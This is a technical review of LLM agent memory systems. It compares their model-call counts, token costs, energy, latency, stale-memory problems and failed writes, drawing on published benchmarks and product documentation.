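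None of those 42 setups saved money when cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones. In one, deleting all older tool results cut an agent's cost by about 30% at a flat token price but raised it by 20% with caching, because each deletion broke the cache. A model should choose better than a random program, and Franke's agent edited its prompt only nine times in the main test, so it broke the cache less often. Franke's provider also charged a quarter of the normal price for cached tokens, and forgetting would be less likely to save money with a provider that discounts them more.

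### From short tests to long use

Short, constructed tests are good at isolating causes. In MERIT's pilot, agents scored zero on the dependent tasks without memory, so their successes with memory must have come from what they remembered. That would be hard to establish from real customer chats, where an agent might guess the answer or find it elsewhere.

These tests provide much weaker evidence about a store that has grown for a year. MERIT's longest sequence has six sessions, and full context used fewer than 3,000 tokens per session on the easiest customer-support tasks. Over hundreds of sessions, vector search would have to search through more outdated versions of each fact, a fact store would accumulate more extraction errors, and full context would become expensive or stop fitting. A short test can't show which of these problems grows fastest. A short test could also favour the wrong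 design, since merging and deleting entries slightly hurt MEMCON in its first 100 tasks and helped only later.

New information can contradict an old memory implicitly. A user who moves to Berlin probably needs a new doctor and a new route to work, but may never say so. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 such scenarios. Models that recognised a memory as outdated did not always apply the new information, and they had particular trouble when one change affected several other facts.

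The best choice also depends on how often facts change, which MERIT sets artificially. In its pilot, the fact store scored 40 points higher than vector search on tasks that needed a changed fact and 15 points lower on tasks that needed one unchanged fact. If those gaps held elsewhere, the fact store would succeed more often overall only when tasks with changed facts made up more than about 27% of the two kinds combined. That share is probably much higher for delivery addresses than for birthdays, and a developer could estimate it from an assistant's logs.

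## Measured latency, hardware load and failed writes

A memory system can track new addresses well and still fail a user who asks before the store is ready, or whose new address was never saved. Accuracy scores rarely reveal either problem. Omri and colleagues studied time and hardware use in ten systems. They logged every call the systems made and classified each one as building the store, searching it or writing the answer. They also recorded the processor's power use and activity.

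Some of the tests used hosted OpenAI models, and others ran entirely on one Nvidia H100, a graphics processor common in data centres. The main H100 test used five LongMemEval histories of about 360,000 tokens each, with 60 questions per history. Qwen3-32B wrote the memories and answered the questions.

### Time and energy on one processor

The figures below cover building all five stores and answering all 300 questions.

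| System | Calls | Time | Energy | Correct answers | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 300 | 16 minutes | 582 kJ | 47.0% | 4.1 kJ |
| Vector search | 610 | 14 minutes | 495 kJ | 39.8% | 4.1 kJ |
| Mem0 | 4,538 | 4.0 hours | 4,878 kJ | 32.0% | 50.8 kJ |
| A-MEM | 19,230 | 11.8 hours | 14,864 kJ | 42.7% | 116.1 kJ |
| Letta | 18,394 | 14.4 hours | 15,429 kJ | 27.7% | 185.9 kJ |

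The call counts seem to include embedding calls, since vector search needs only 300 language-model calls to answer 300 questions. Letta, the only strictly agentic system in the table, used 31 times as much energy as vector search and got about 36 fewer questions right. A-MEM used 30 times as much energy as vector search and got about nine more questions right, but keyword search got 13 more right than A-MEM. Letta used about 4.3 kilowatt-hours in total, so the electricity is cheap, but occupying an H100 for 14 hours presumably costs much more.

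Most of that time was spent writing memories. Letta took about 13.3 hours to build its stores and Mem0 took about 4.0, while keyword search and vector search finished indexing in under a minute. Running these builds in the background hides the delay but doesn't reduce the energy they use.

Most of the tokens processed while building memories are input, because the model reads a long stretch of text and then produces a short entry. Output made up 4.6% of the tokens in the median system and only 0.9% in Letta. If the same server also answers live questions, a long prompt from a build can delay replies to users.

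The accuracy comparison isn't entirely fair. Each system could fetch at most ten entries, which puts Mem0 at a disadvantage because its entries are short facts. Letta received the history in pieces of 512 tokens instead of 4,096, because larger pieces kept overflowing its context window. It therefore processed about 3,500 pieces instead of 440, which probably added many calls. But Omri and colleagues also capped Letta's repeated tool calls. Without the cap, local models could emit hundreds of duplicate memory calls, so Letta's totals might have been much higher.

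Longer histories make the agentic designs relatively more expensive. When Omri and colleagues extended one user's history from 64,000 tokens to about 1 million, token use grew faster than the history in Letta, A-MEM and MIRIX, which sorts memories into several specialised stores. This happened because the model has to examine a larger store at each write. Letta's token use rose especially steeply once the history passed 256,000 tokens.

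Disk space is a smaller worry. At 1 million tokens, Mem0's store took up about 12 megabytes and HippoRAG 2's, the largest, took up about 62. For 100,000 users with that much data each, vector search would need about 0.7 terabytes and HippoRAG 2 about 6.2. None of the systems prunes old memories by default, so the stores keep growing. Search times stayed nearly flat, however.

### How long a question takes

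On the H100, the wait before an answer began ranged from about 0.1 seconds for Mem0 to 22.6 seconds for SimpleMem. Mem0 runs one embedding search, while SimpleMem can have the model plan its searches and check the results. Letta's total time minus its build time was about 13 seconds per question, compared with about 3 seconds for vector search.

Omri and colleagues measured how much longer slow questions took than typical ones by dividing the 95th-percentile response time by the median. The ratio was about 1.3 for vector search and 3.9 for Letta. Letta's higher ratio is expected, since the model decides how often to search. GraphRAG had the highest ratio, 5.9, even though it uses a model to extract a graph at fixed points, so a fixed pipeline for writing memories doesn't guarantee steady response times.

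A memory system saves the most waiting time when the history is long. With GPT-4.1-mini, putting a whole 360,000-token history in the prompt took about 38 seconds per question. Omri and colleagues report under 0.1 seconds for Mem0. That figure probably excludes the time spent writing the answer, since they report about 2.2 seconds for Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini across a wider set of tests.

When histories are short, a memory system can save little waiting time. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) timed six memory systems in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, apparently on LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini.

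| Method | Time per question | Build time | Build tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 1.7 seconds | None | None |
| MemSkill | 0.3 seconds | 0.6 hours | 1.8 million |
| SimpleMem | 1.1 seconds | 3.5 hours | 1.3 million |
| Nemori | 1.1 seconds | 3.3 hours | 7.0 million |
| A-MEM | 1.2 seconds | 15.0 hours | 1.5 million |
| MAGMA | 1.5 seconds | 7.3 hours | 2.7 million |
| MemoryOS | 32.4 seconds | 7.8 hours | 4.0 million |

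A-MEM took 15 hours to build and then answered questions about half a second faster than full context. MemSkill was the fastest to build and to answer, but its answers scored lowest. Nemori, which divides a conversation into episodes, used nearly five times as many build tokens as A-MEM but finished in about a fifth of the time, so token count doesn't reliably predict build time.

Jiang and colleagues conclude from MemoryOS's 32.4 seconds that its design, which moves memories between several tiers, is impractical for interactive use. But *MemForest* measured only 2.3 seconds per question for MemoryOS, using Qwen3-30B on an H100. SimpleMem's results differ even more. Its search took 0.009 seconds in Jiang and colleagues' test, while Omri and colleagues measured a wait of 22.6 seconds, perhaps because only they used its optional planning and checking rounds.

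Measurements of where the time goes also differ. *Hippocampus* (2026), which presents another memory system, reports that A-MEM and MemoryOS each spent nearly half their running time on retrieval. Jiang and colleagues report that retrieval takes 5% of A-MEM's time per question and 97% of MemoryOS's. The setup can affect a timing more than the design does, so a single timing is weak evidence against a design.

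### The missing cost of maintenance

Jiang and colleagues left maintenance out of their cost table because systems often do it in the background, but the developer still pays for those calls. Papers that introduce memory systems often omit these calls too. Huang and colleagues single out A-MEM and Zep, whose designs both include maintenance steps.

The omission could be large. *MemForest* reports that maintenance takes 91% of the time Mem0 spends on language-model calls during builds, and 94% for MemoryOS. But it defines maintenance broadly, to include comparing new facts with old ones. Jiang and colleagues may have counted some of that work as building, in which case their table omits a smaller share of the time.

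Much of this work consists of rewriting text that hasn't changed. MemoryOS keeps a profile of the user and has a model rewrite it as new information arrives. In *MemForest*'s traces, 77.5% of the output tokens in these rewrites reproduced what the profile already contained. The profile soon reached its limit of 2,000 tokens, and new facts then displaced old ones. The final version was missing 87% of all the facts that had ever entered the profile. A limit of 8,000 tokens preserved more facts, but 93% of each rewrite was repetition.

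*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) tested 12 memory systems and found that changing only the affected entries was more cost-efficient than reorganising the whole store.

### Why more hardware barely speeds up one user's writes

Much of the delay occurs because the calls run one after another. When Mem0 processes a new fact, the model has to compare it with the current store, which the previous fact may have changed, so each write waits for the one before it.

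As a result, the H100 processor's tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic for language models, were active only 12% of the time while Mem0 built a store. When Omri and colleagues built stores for ten users at once, the processor completed them at 9.6 times the rate. HippoRAG 2's rate rose only 1.4-fold, because it already keeps the processor busy by sending work in large batches.

Ten users can share a processor efficiently, but each still waits for a long chain of calls. *MemForest* replayed the calls of four systems, including Mem0 and MemoryOS, with simulated unlimited hardware, starting each call as soon as its inputs existed. No memory build became more than 1.6 times faster. Omri and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a 235-billion-parameter model spread over eight H100s, where Mem0 took 8.9 hours to build its memory and HippoRAG 2 took 40 minutes.

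This finding should hold for newer models. A faster model would shorten each call, so the hours in the tables are probably out of date, but the calls would still have to run one after another. A newer model wouldn't necessarily make fewer calls, since the code of a fixed pipeline determines when they happen. The accuracy scores depend more on which model is used. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o-mini are weak by current standards, and a stronger model might write better memories or run Letta without repeating itself.

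### When the next session starts too soon

A slow write does no harm unless someone needs the memory before the write finishes. If the user mentions her move to Berlin and immediately starts a new conversation to ask for a restaurant, she has to either wait for the write or accept an answer based on outdated memories.

Omri and colleagues measured this freshness problem with 20 physics tasks from MemoryArena, in which later sessions depend on earlier results. They recorded how long each system took to read and write, then replayed those timings with a new session arriving every five seconds. When the program didn't wait for writes to finish, SimpleMem, MIRIX, Letta, Mem0 and A-MEM all searched stores that were one or more sessions behind. Keyword search and vector search stayed up to date. Keyword search needed about a millisecond to store a session, while Mem0 and MIRIX needed about ten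 seconds, and some writes took more than 100 seconds.

If sessions keep arriving faster than the program can write them to memory, the store falls further behind. For example, if each write takes ten seconds and a session arrives every five, the program will have written only ten of the 20 sessions that arrive in the first 100 seconds. Waiting for each write to finish before starting the next session would keep the store current, but the 20 sessions would take 200 seconds.

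A five-second interval is unrealistically short for a person chatting with an assistant. With one session a minute, a ten-second write would usually finish in time. The problem is more serious for agents that work without pauses and for users who import a lot of text at once. *MemForest* reports that processing a single LoCoMo conversation of about 20,000 tokens on one H100 took Mem0 19 minutes, MemoryOS 46 minutes and Zep 53 minutes. Mem0's time is inflated because the test program made separate writes for the two speakers, one after the other.

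Some services are much faster. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that new facts became searchable in a service called MemClaw after a median of about 0.8 seconds, though the test used only a few facts on a new account.

Benchmarks can hide the delay by pausing between loading text and testing recall. *RECON* (2026), for example, pauses for 60 seconds with the memory system Hindsight and 600 seconds with another, Supermemory. This is a reasonable way to test recall, but the score doesn't show what a user would experience during the pause.

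A program can also let the agent read recent raw messages until the memory is ready, as *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) discusses. As with vector search, the agent would then have to work out whether Berlin or Paris is current.

### Writes that fail

Many memory systems require the model to write its output in a strict format such as JSON, in which every value has a named field. If the model leaves out a bracket or invents a field name, the program may be unable to store the result, in which case the time spent generating it is wasted.

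Jiang and colleagues counted such errors in two systems, using GPT-4o-mini and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-3B.

| System | Format errors, GPT-4o-mini | Format errors, Qwen-2.5-3B | Answer score, GPT-4o-mini | Answer score, Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMem | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.289 | 0.102 |
| Nemori | 17.9% | 30.4% | 0.781 | 0.447 |

They call the result a "silent failure" in which the agent converses fluently while failed writes corrupt its memory. But the table defines the errors as recoverable, which means a more forgiving program could still read the output, so 30.4% isn't the share of memories Nemori lost. The lower answer scores don't prove that memories were lost either, because the smaller model also wrote the answers. SimpleMem had far fewer format errors than Nemori but lost a larger share of its score.

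Omri and colleagues ran a better test by keeping GPT-4o-mini as the answering model and changing only the model that built the store. MIRIX relies on several sub-agents to make correctly formatted tool calls, and with Qwen3-1.7B it produced a store with no useful evidence. Mem0, SimpleMem and A-MEM lost accuracy gradually as the model got smaller. GraphRAG scored 47% to 48% with every model from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-4o-mini. The smallest usable model therefore depends on how well the memory system tolerates errors.

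A current frontier model can also fail to save its notes, as these older, small models did. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had models run a simulated wholesale business for 90 days. Each model started a new conversation every morning and kept its own notes between days. The program rejected any attempt to write more than 4,000 bytes in one call and returned an instruction to save the text in parts.

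Gemini 4 Argon kept a notebook that was agentic memory in the strict sense, and it often tried to rewrite the whole notebook at once. It had 1,949 writes refused, each with a clear error message, and recovered from only 44% of them on the same day, while the other models recovered from 91% to 100% of theirs. In 15 of its 54 runs, it went at least 40 days in a row without saving a note, and those runs scored far below its average for the same tasks.

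Other failures produce no visible error. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a deployment in which one code path never called the function that writes memories, so the store stayed empty. In another case, a reasoning model had to merge hundreds of lessons in one call, ran out of output space and returned incomplete JSON. Splitting the job into smaller batches fixed the problem. The paper recommends checking that the number of entries in the store grows.

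That check can't detect a correctly formatted write filed in the wrong place. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) tested a store in which each fact has a label for its subject, such as the time of a colleague's daily meeting, and a new fact replaces the old one with the same label. With correct labels, none of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value. When 20% of updates received a separate label by mistake, 37.0% of prompts contained one. Giving an update the label of an unrelated fact can remove a value that is still current. At a rate of 20%, this mistake made the current value unavailable for 22.5% of questions.

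In a controlled test of this filing task, four language models recognised more than 98% of the matching labels but still gave worse results than a simple set of rules, because they occasionally merged unrelated facts. On LongMemEval, where the models had to create the labels themselves, they matched at most 6.2% of updates to the facts those updates should have replaced. Deng and Sinchaisri point out that a final-answer score can miss such errors, because the model may happen to pick the current value from a prompt that also contains the old one.

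## Ways to make fewer model calls, in research and in products

In the formula *Tw* + *M* + *N*(*r* + 1), only the *N* calls that write the answers are unavoidable. Developers have tried to reduce the rest by writing to memory less often, postponing work until a question needs it, and giving routine decisions to small models. A few newer systems, like vector search, call a model only to write the answers.

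### Fewer calls when writing

The simplest way to save is to handle several turns in one call. In the invented example of 800 write calls, suppose each call reads 1,500 tokens of instructions and 500 tokens of conversation. If each call handles ten times as much conversation, 80 calls are enough. At the Claude Fable 5.2 price, the build cost falls from $19.20 to $10.56. Making 90% fewer calls cuts the cost by only 45% because the model still reads the same conversation and writes the same memories.

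*LightMem* (2025) combines batching with filtering. A small compression model, which needs less than 2 gigabytes of graphics memory, first strips out text that seems to carry little information. The program groups what remains by topic, and a language model summarises each group. The program adds new entries to the store immediately and reconciles them with older entries after the user has gone.

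*LightMem* reports using up to 117 times fewer tokens and up to 159 times fewer API calls than competing systems on LongMemEval. These figures probably cover only the calls made during the conversation, not the postponed updates. In He and colleagues' retest, LightMem made about 37 times fewer calls than A-MEM and answered seven fewer of 100 questions correctly.

Filtering is risky because the program discards text before anyone knows what the questions will be. LightMem ignores the assistant's messages by default, and its score rose by eight points when He and colleagues included them.

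*SimpleMem* filters passages by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable, and therefore how informative, they are. It compresses what is left into short entries and merges related ones within a session. In the same retest, it matched A-MEM's accuracy with one fourteenth of the calls, so filtering doesn't have to lower accuracy. *LeanMem* (2026) compresses some kinds of information more than others, depending on how exact the record has to be. It reports using up to 17 times fewer tokens than A-MEM to build its memory, and accuracy up to 20 points higher, though the two figures may come from different tests.

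Mem0's 2026 pipeline no longer compares new facts with existing memories. One model call extracts the facts, and the program adds them to the store. Mem0's *The 2026 Token Optimization Playbook* claims that this cuts write calls by 60% to 70% "without meaningfully degrading memory quality", but reports no test of either claim. The percentage seems to come from reducing three calls per memory, the number the page gives for traditional pipelines, to one. Mem0's basic 2025 pipeline made two, so the change would halve its calls.

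An add-only store keeps both "Lives in Paris" and "Lives in Berlin". Mem0 leaves such conflicts to the search or to a later background process, which would bring back some of the calls. Skipping updates may do little harm if facts rarely change, and Bao and colleagues found a slight gain on LoCoMo when they switched off Mem0's updates and deletions. The harm could be greater for an assistant that acts on changing facts. In MERIT, the fact store's main advantage over vector search was that it overwrote old values.

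Writing memories in the background mainly shortens the user's wait. It can also save some calls, because a program that waits until the end of a session can merge three changes to a refund into one update. A background job can also process unrelated memories in parallel, which is difficult when each write has to finish before the next message. The drawback is that the memory store can be out of date, so the user's new address may be missing when they next ask for a restaurant.

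### Postponing the work until a question arrives

A-MEM makes many calls to link and revise notes that may never be needed to answer a question. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (Ji, Li and Hooi, 2026) presents MRAgent, which leaves most of this work until someone asks a question. When it stores new memories, MRAgent uses a model to extract events and facts, together with keywords and short labels that describe how each keyword relates to a memory. It does not revise older memories.

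MRAgent writes memories through a fixed pipeline, but the model directs retrieval. When a question arrives, the model chooses keywords, reads their labels and opens only the memories that look relevant. Those memories can suggest new keywords, and the model continues until it judges the evidence sufficient. In one example, the answer depends on what Caroline was doing when Nate had a video game tournament. A single search finds only the tournament. MRAgent learns that it took place in July, then looks for Caroline's activities that month.

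Ji and colleagues measured the total cost of building the store and answering on LongMemEval, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| System | Tokens per history | Time per history | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 632,000 | 1,122 seconds | 53.0% |
| MemoryOS | 273,000 | 3,136 seconds | 54.9% |
| LangMem | 3,268,000 | 1,210 seconds | 53.8% |
| Mem0 | 245,000 | 533 seconds | 53.0% |
| MRAgent | 118,000 | 586 seconds | 73.0% |

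MRAgent used less than a fifth of A-MEM's tokens and was far more accurate. It took 10% longer than Mem0. A single vector search scored 54.7%, about the same as the four memory systems compared with MRAgent.

LongMemEval is a favourable test for this design because each history has only one question. On LoCoMo, each conversation has about 150 questions, so the model might repeat the postponed work many times. MRAgent's 118,000 tokens are roughly the length of one LongMemEval history, so putting the whole history in the prompt would have used about as many tokens in a single call. The main comparison doesn't include this full-context baseline.

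Postponing work until the store is read makes the model that reads it more important. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched stores that Gemini had written, MRAgent's score rose from 73.0% to 86.8%. In Peng's experiment with Mem0 and Zep, using a better model for reading helped less than using one for writing, perhaps because those systems leave less work for reading.

Ji and colleagues say that the model stops searching at about the right time. On LoCoMo questions about dates, it averaged 2.42 rounds of searching, of which up to 2.40 found useful evidence. On questions that also need general knowledge, it averaged 2.60 rounds, of which only 1.09 were useful, so some of those rounds could still be cut. They also acknowledge that deep searches are slow and that the store only grows, because the system never merges or deletes memories.

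*LazyMem* (2026) also waits until a question arrives, but uses a trained model with 4 billion parameters to do the work. A broad search collects raw passages, and the small model condenses them into notes for the main model. *LazyMem* scored 85% on LongMemEval while passing the main model an average of 213 tokens, compared with about 14,600 when the main model read the retrieved passages directly.

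At the Fable 5.2 price, 14,600 tokens cost 11.7 cents and 213 tokens cost 0.2 cents. Using the small model to read the same passages would add about 0.15 cents at Claude Haiku 5.5's price of $0.10 per million input tokens. Each question would then take more calls than vector search but cost much less. The main model can't recover anything the small model leaves out, but the raw text remains available for later questions.

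### Smaller models for routine decisions

*Agent Zero Memory* runs a small classifier on each message before any memory search. If the classifier labels the message self-contained, the assistant replies without searching. Otherwise, three search loops run in parallel, one each over a timeline of events, a graph of people and projects, and curated notes about the user. A final step merges their answers.

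Skipping all this for requests that shouldn't need it, such as translating a sentence, could save a lot. Across the eight models tested on LongMemEval, the median question took 6 to 21 seconds and the average cost ranged from 0.2 to 5.2 cents. The developers leave testing the classifier to future work, and their two benchmarks are poorly suited to testing it because nearly every question is about the past. A model in an ordinary search loop can also skip the search at no extra cost, so the classifier saves calls only compared with a system that always searches.

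The classifier may also make mistakes on the requests where memory matters most. For example, a request for a macaron recipe looks self-contained, but macarons contain almond flour and the user may have mentioned a nut allergy.

A developer can also keep all three searches and run them on a cheaper model. On LongMemEval, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 92.2% at 0.18 cents per question, while GPT-5.5 scored 95.6% at 3.5 cents. *Agent Zero Memory* says the gap is small because of the quality of the memory. But the choice of model mattered more on LoCoMo, where GPT-5.4-mini scored 81.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.6%.

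Many memory decisions need only a yes, a no or a choice from a short list. *Jev-Mem* (Jiang, Li and Li, 2026) gives these decisions to Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI adapted from a language model. Jev returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of generating text, so it responds quickly. One call can cover several decisions about the same material.

When a new message arrives, an ordinary search finds a limited number of older memories that might be related. Jev estimates whether each one is related to the new message, for example because one event caused the other. When a question arrives, Jev estimates which kinds of link to follow. The search stops when Jev rates the evidence found so far as sufficient, with nothing important missing or contradictory, or when further searching seems unlikely to help. A large language model then writes the answer.

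On LoCoMo, Jiang and colleagues report a build time of 158 seconds, 6.6 times faster than the fastest rival memory system, and 0.93 seconds per question, a 37% reduction. The judge's score was 0.777, about 0.08 above the best rival. However, Jev can't compose a search query or write a merged note, so the system must still call a large model when it needs new text. The system keeps every original message, so a wrong decision about a link can hide evidence but not destroy it.

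*Jetriever* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces search entirely with Jev. The program stores raw exchanges without any model calls. For each question, Jev rates how likely each stored exchange is to help with the answer, and the five best go to the answering model. This avoids the guesswork about relevance that a search involves. In one example, a user whose high blood pressure was on record asked for cold medicine. Jev ranked the exchange recording the blood pressure first out of 241, while an embedding search ranked it 54th and a keyword search 178th.

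On *Keep It InMind*'s indirect requests, which Li and colleagues also designed, Jetriever used the relevant fact in 76.0% of 125 tasks. The best earlier result was 16.0%, and the same answering model reached only 84.0% when it was given the fact directly. Jetriever also beat ReFind on a broader sample from MemoryAgentBench, 55.4% to 44.3%, but that sample had only 60 questions, and the two systems tied on 44 of them.

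A general-purpose small model may not be a good substitute for Jev. On 20 of the indirect requests, Qwen3.5-9B and Jev each put the right exchange in their top 50 90% of the time, but Qwen3.5-9B ranked it first only 40% of the time, compared with 85% for Jev.

Jetriever makes far more model evaluations than a search loop, but each one is very cheap. Rating 241 exchanges cost 0.8 cents. The cost grows in proportion to the size of the store, so rating 10,000 exchanges would cost about 35 cents per question. A developer could rate only the most promising exchanges, but choosing them with an ordinary search would bring back the original problem of missed facts. Jetriever therefore seems best suited to fairly small stores and to questions where missing a fact could do harm.

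Small models that generate text can also do some of this work. *Lightweight LLM Agent Memory* (2026) presents a different system, also called LightMem, and reports a median retrieval time of 83 milliseconds and a word-overlap score on LoCoMo about 2.5 points above A-MEM's.

### No model calls outside the answer

*Zero-Mem* (Huang, 2026) builds an elaborate memory structure without using a language model. The system stores the original messages and links those that involve the same people or things in a graph. A separate hierarchy records when and in which session each message occurred. Small encoder models do the processing. For each question, the program decides how much weight to give the graph and the hierarchy, retrieves from both, and applies fixed rules to discard conflicting evidence. It calls a language model only once, to write the answer.

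Zero-Mem cut the time spent on memory operations by 57.6% compared with the fastest baseline, with the same answering model and the same amount of retrieved text. Huang's abstract describes its accuracy only as "competitive performance", without a score, so it's hard to tell how much accuracy was lost, if any. Users may not notice the time saved. If a search takes 0.3 seconds and the answer takes three, cutting the search time by 57.6% shortens the total wait by about 5%.

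Ordinary vector search saves the same calls, so Zero-Mem's advantage depends mainly on whether its graph and hierarchy find evidence that a good search with a reranker would miss. Its rules for conflicting evidence may also be a weakness. A rule that prefers the newest statement would handle the move from Paris to Berlin correctly, but might treat a later remark about a weekend in Rome as another move.

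Several other systems from 2026 also keep the original text and reduce the language model's role:

- Piehl and Ye (2026), in *MemFit*, store each turn word for word and search by keywords and meaning, with a reranker. Adding a turn takes no language-model call. They report a several-fold cut in build cost, not its elimination, perhaps because the system also indexes the turns with summaries.
- *MemMachine* (2026) calls a model to summarise a session that has outgrown its window and to maintain a profile of the user, but not to extract facts from every message. An optional mode lets the model search repeatedly.
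- Adler and Zehavi (2026), in *Storage Is Not Memory*, argue that extracting facts in advance is a mistake, because a search can't recover what the extraction discarded. Their system, True Memory, keeps events unaltered in a single database file, runs on an ordinary processor and scored 93.0% on LoCoMo.

True Memory's score is almost the same as the scores reported for Mem0 with extraction (92.5%) and Agent Zero Memory with three stores (93.6%). The systems used different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison. LoCoMo may also be too inaccurate to show which system is better. If 6.4% of its answer key is wrong, as Penfield Labs found, a system that answered every question correctly might score only about 94%.

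### What product documentation discloses

Agno, an agent framework, offers both kinds of memory. In its agentic mode, the main model decides when to update memory. Agno's *Production Best Practices* warns that each update pauses the main conversation for a nested model call, which receives detailed instructions and all of the user's existing memories. An update therefore becomes more expensive as the store grows, even if it changes only one fact.

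Agno gives a hypothetical example of a user with 100 memories who has a ten-message conversation at 500 tokens per message, or 5,000 tokens in total. If the agent also updates memory seven times, using 5,000 tokens per update, the total rises to 40,000. Agno describes this as eight times more expensive.

For most uses, Agno recommends automatic memory, a fixed pipeline that makes one background call per run and loads all existing memories each time. If each message is one run and each call uses 5,000 tokens, ten messages would use 55,000 tokens, more than the agentic mode in Agno's example. Automatic memory doesn't delay the reply and keeps memory instructions out of the main prompt, but it saves money only if the agent would otherwise make more updates than there are messages, or if the background call runs on a cheaper model. Agno recommends agentic memory when an update has to take effect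 immediately or when users give commands such as "forget my address".

Some of Agno's other advice could cause new mistakes. It suggests using a cheaper model for agentic memory updates, but that model may write worse memories. Its sample code for controlling growth deletes any memory not updated for 90 days. If a user mentioned a nut allergy once in January, the agent would lose that memory by May but keep a frequently revised preference about music. A safer rule would also depend on how much harm forgetting a memory could do.

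Amazon Web Services' *AGENTCOST03-BP01 Design cost-effective retrieval systems with tiered memory* advises developers to reduce reads by fetching what a task needs once, at the start, and keeping it in the agent's working context. It suggests starting with five passages and adjusting the number to balance completeness against cost. An agent that fetches five new 500-token passages at each of ten steps adds 25,000 tokens to the prompt, compared with 2,500 for a single fetch at the start.

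Fetching memories once at the start works if the agent can tell then what it will need. It would fail in the example of Caroline and the tournament, where the agent has to find the month before it can search for her activities. In a long task, the agent could also keep using an old refund amount after the customer has changed it. A reasonable compromise might be to fetch once by default and let the model search again when something is missing.

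With Anthropic's memory tool and Letta's agents, the bill depends on how often the model uses its memory, so a developer can't work it out from a price list alone.

Mem0 published a small test using one question about outdoor lights and a store of 24 entries. The prompt was 594 tokens with every entry included and 166 with only the five most relevant, and both answers were correct. At the Fable 5.2 price, the shorter prompt saves about a third of a cent. The test covers only reading, not the calls that wrote the memories, and any search that fetched five short entries would probably save a similar amount.

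Among these guides, Mem0 comes closest to providing production data. It states that agents in continuous use often reach prompts of 80,000 to 120,000 tokens within two to three weeks, but doesn't say how many agents it examined, what they were doing or how much of the prompt came from memory. Its projections are also inconsistent: loading 200 entries takes 3,200 tokens in one place and 4,600 in another. Agno and AWS publish no measured costs, although both advise developers to monitor their own. Agno adds that developers can learn little from a test with five memories about behaviour with more than 100.
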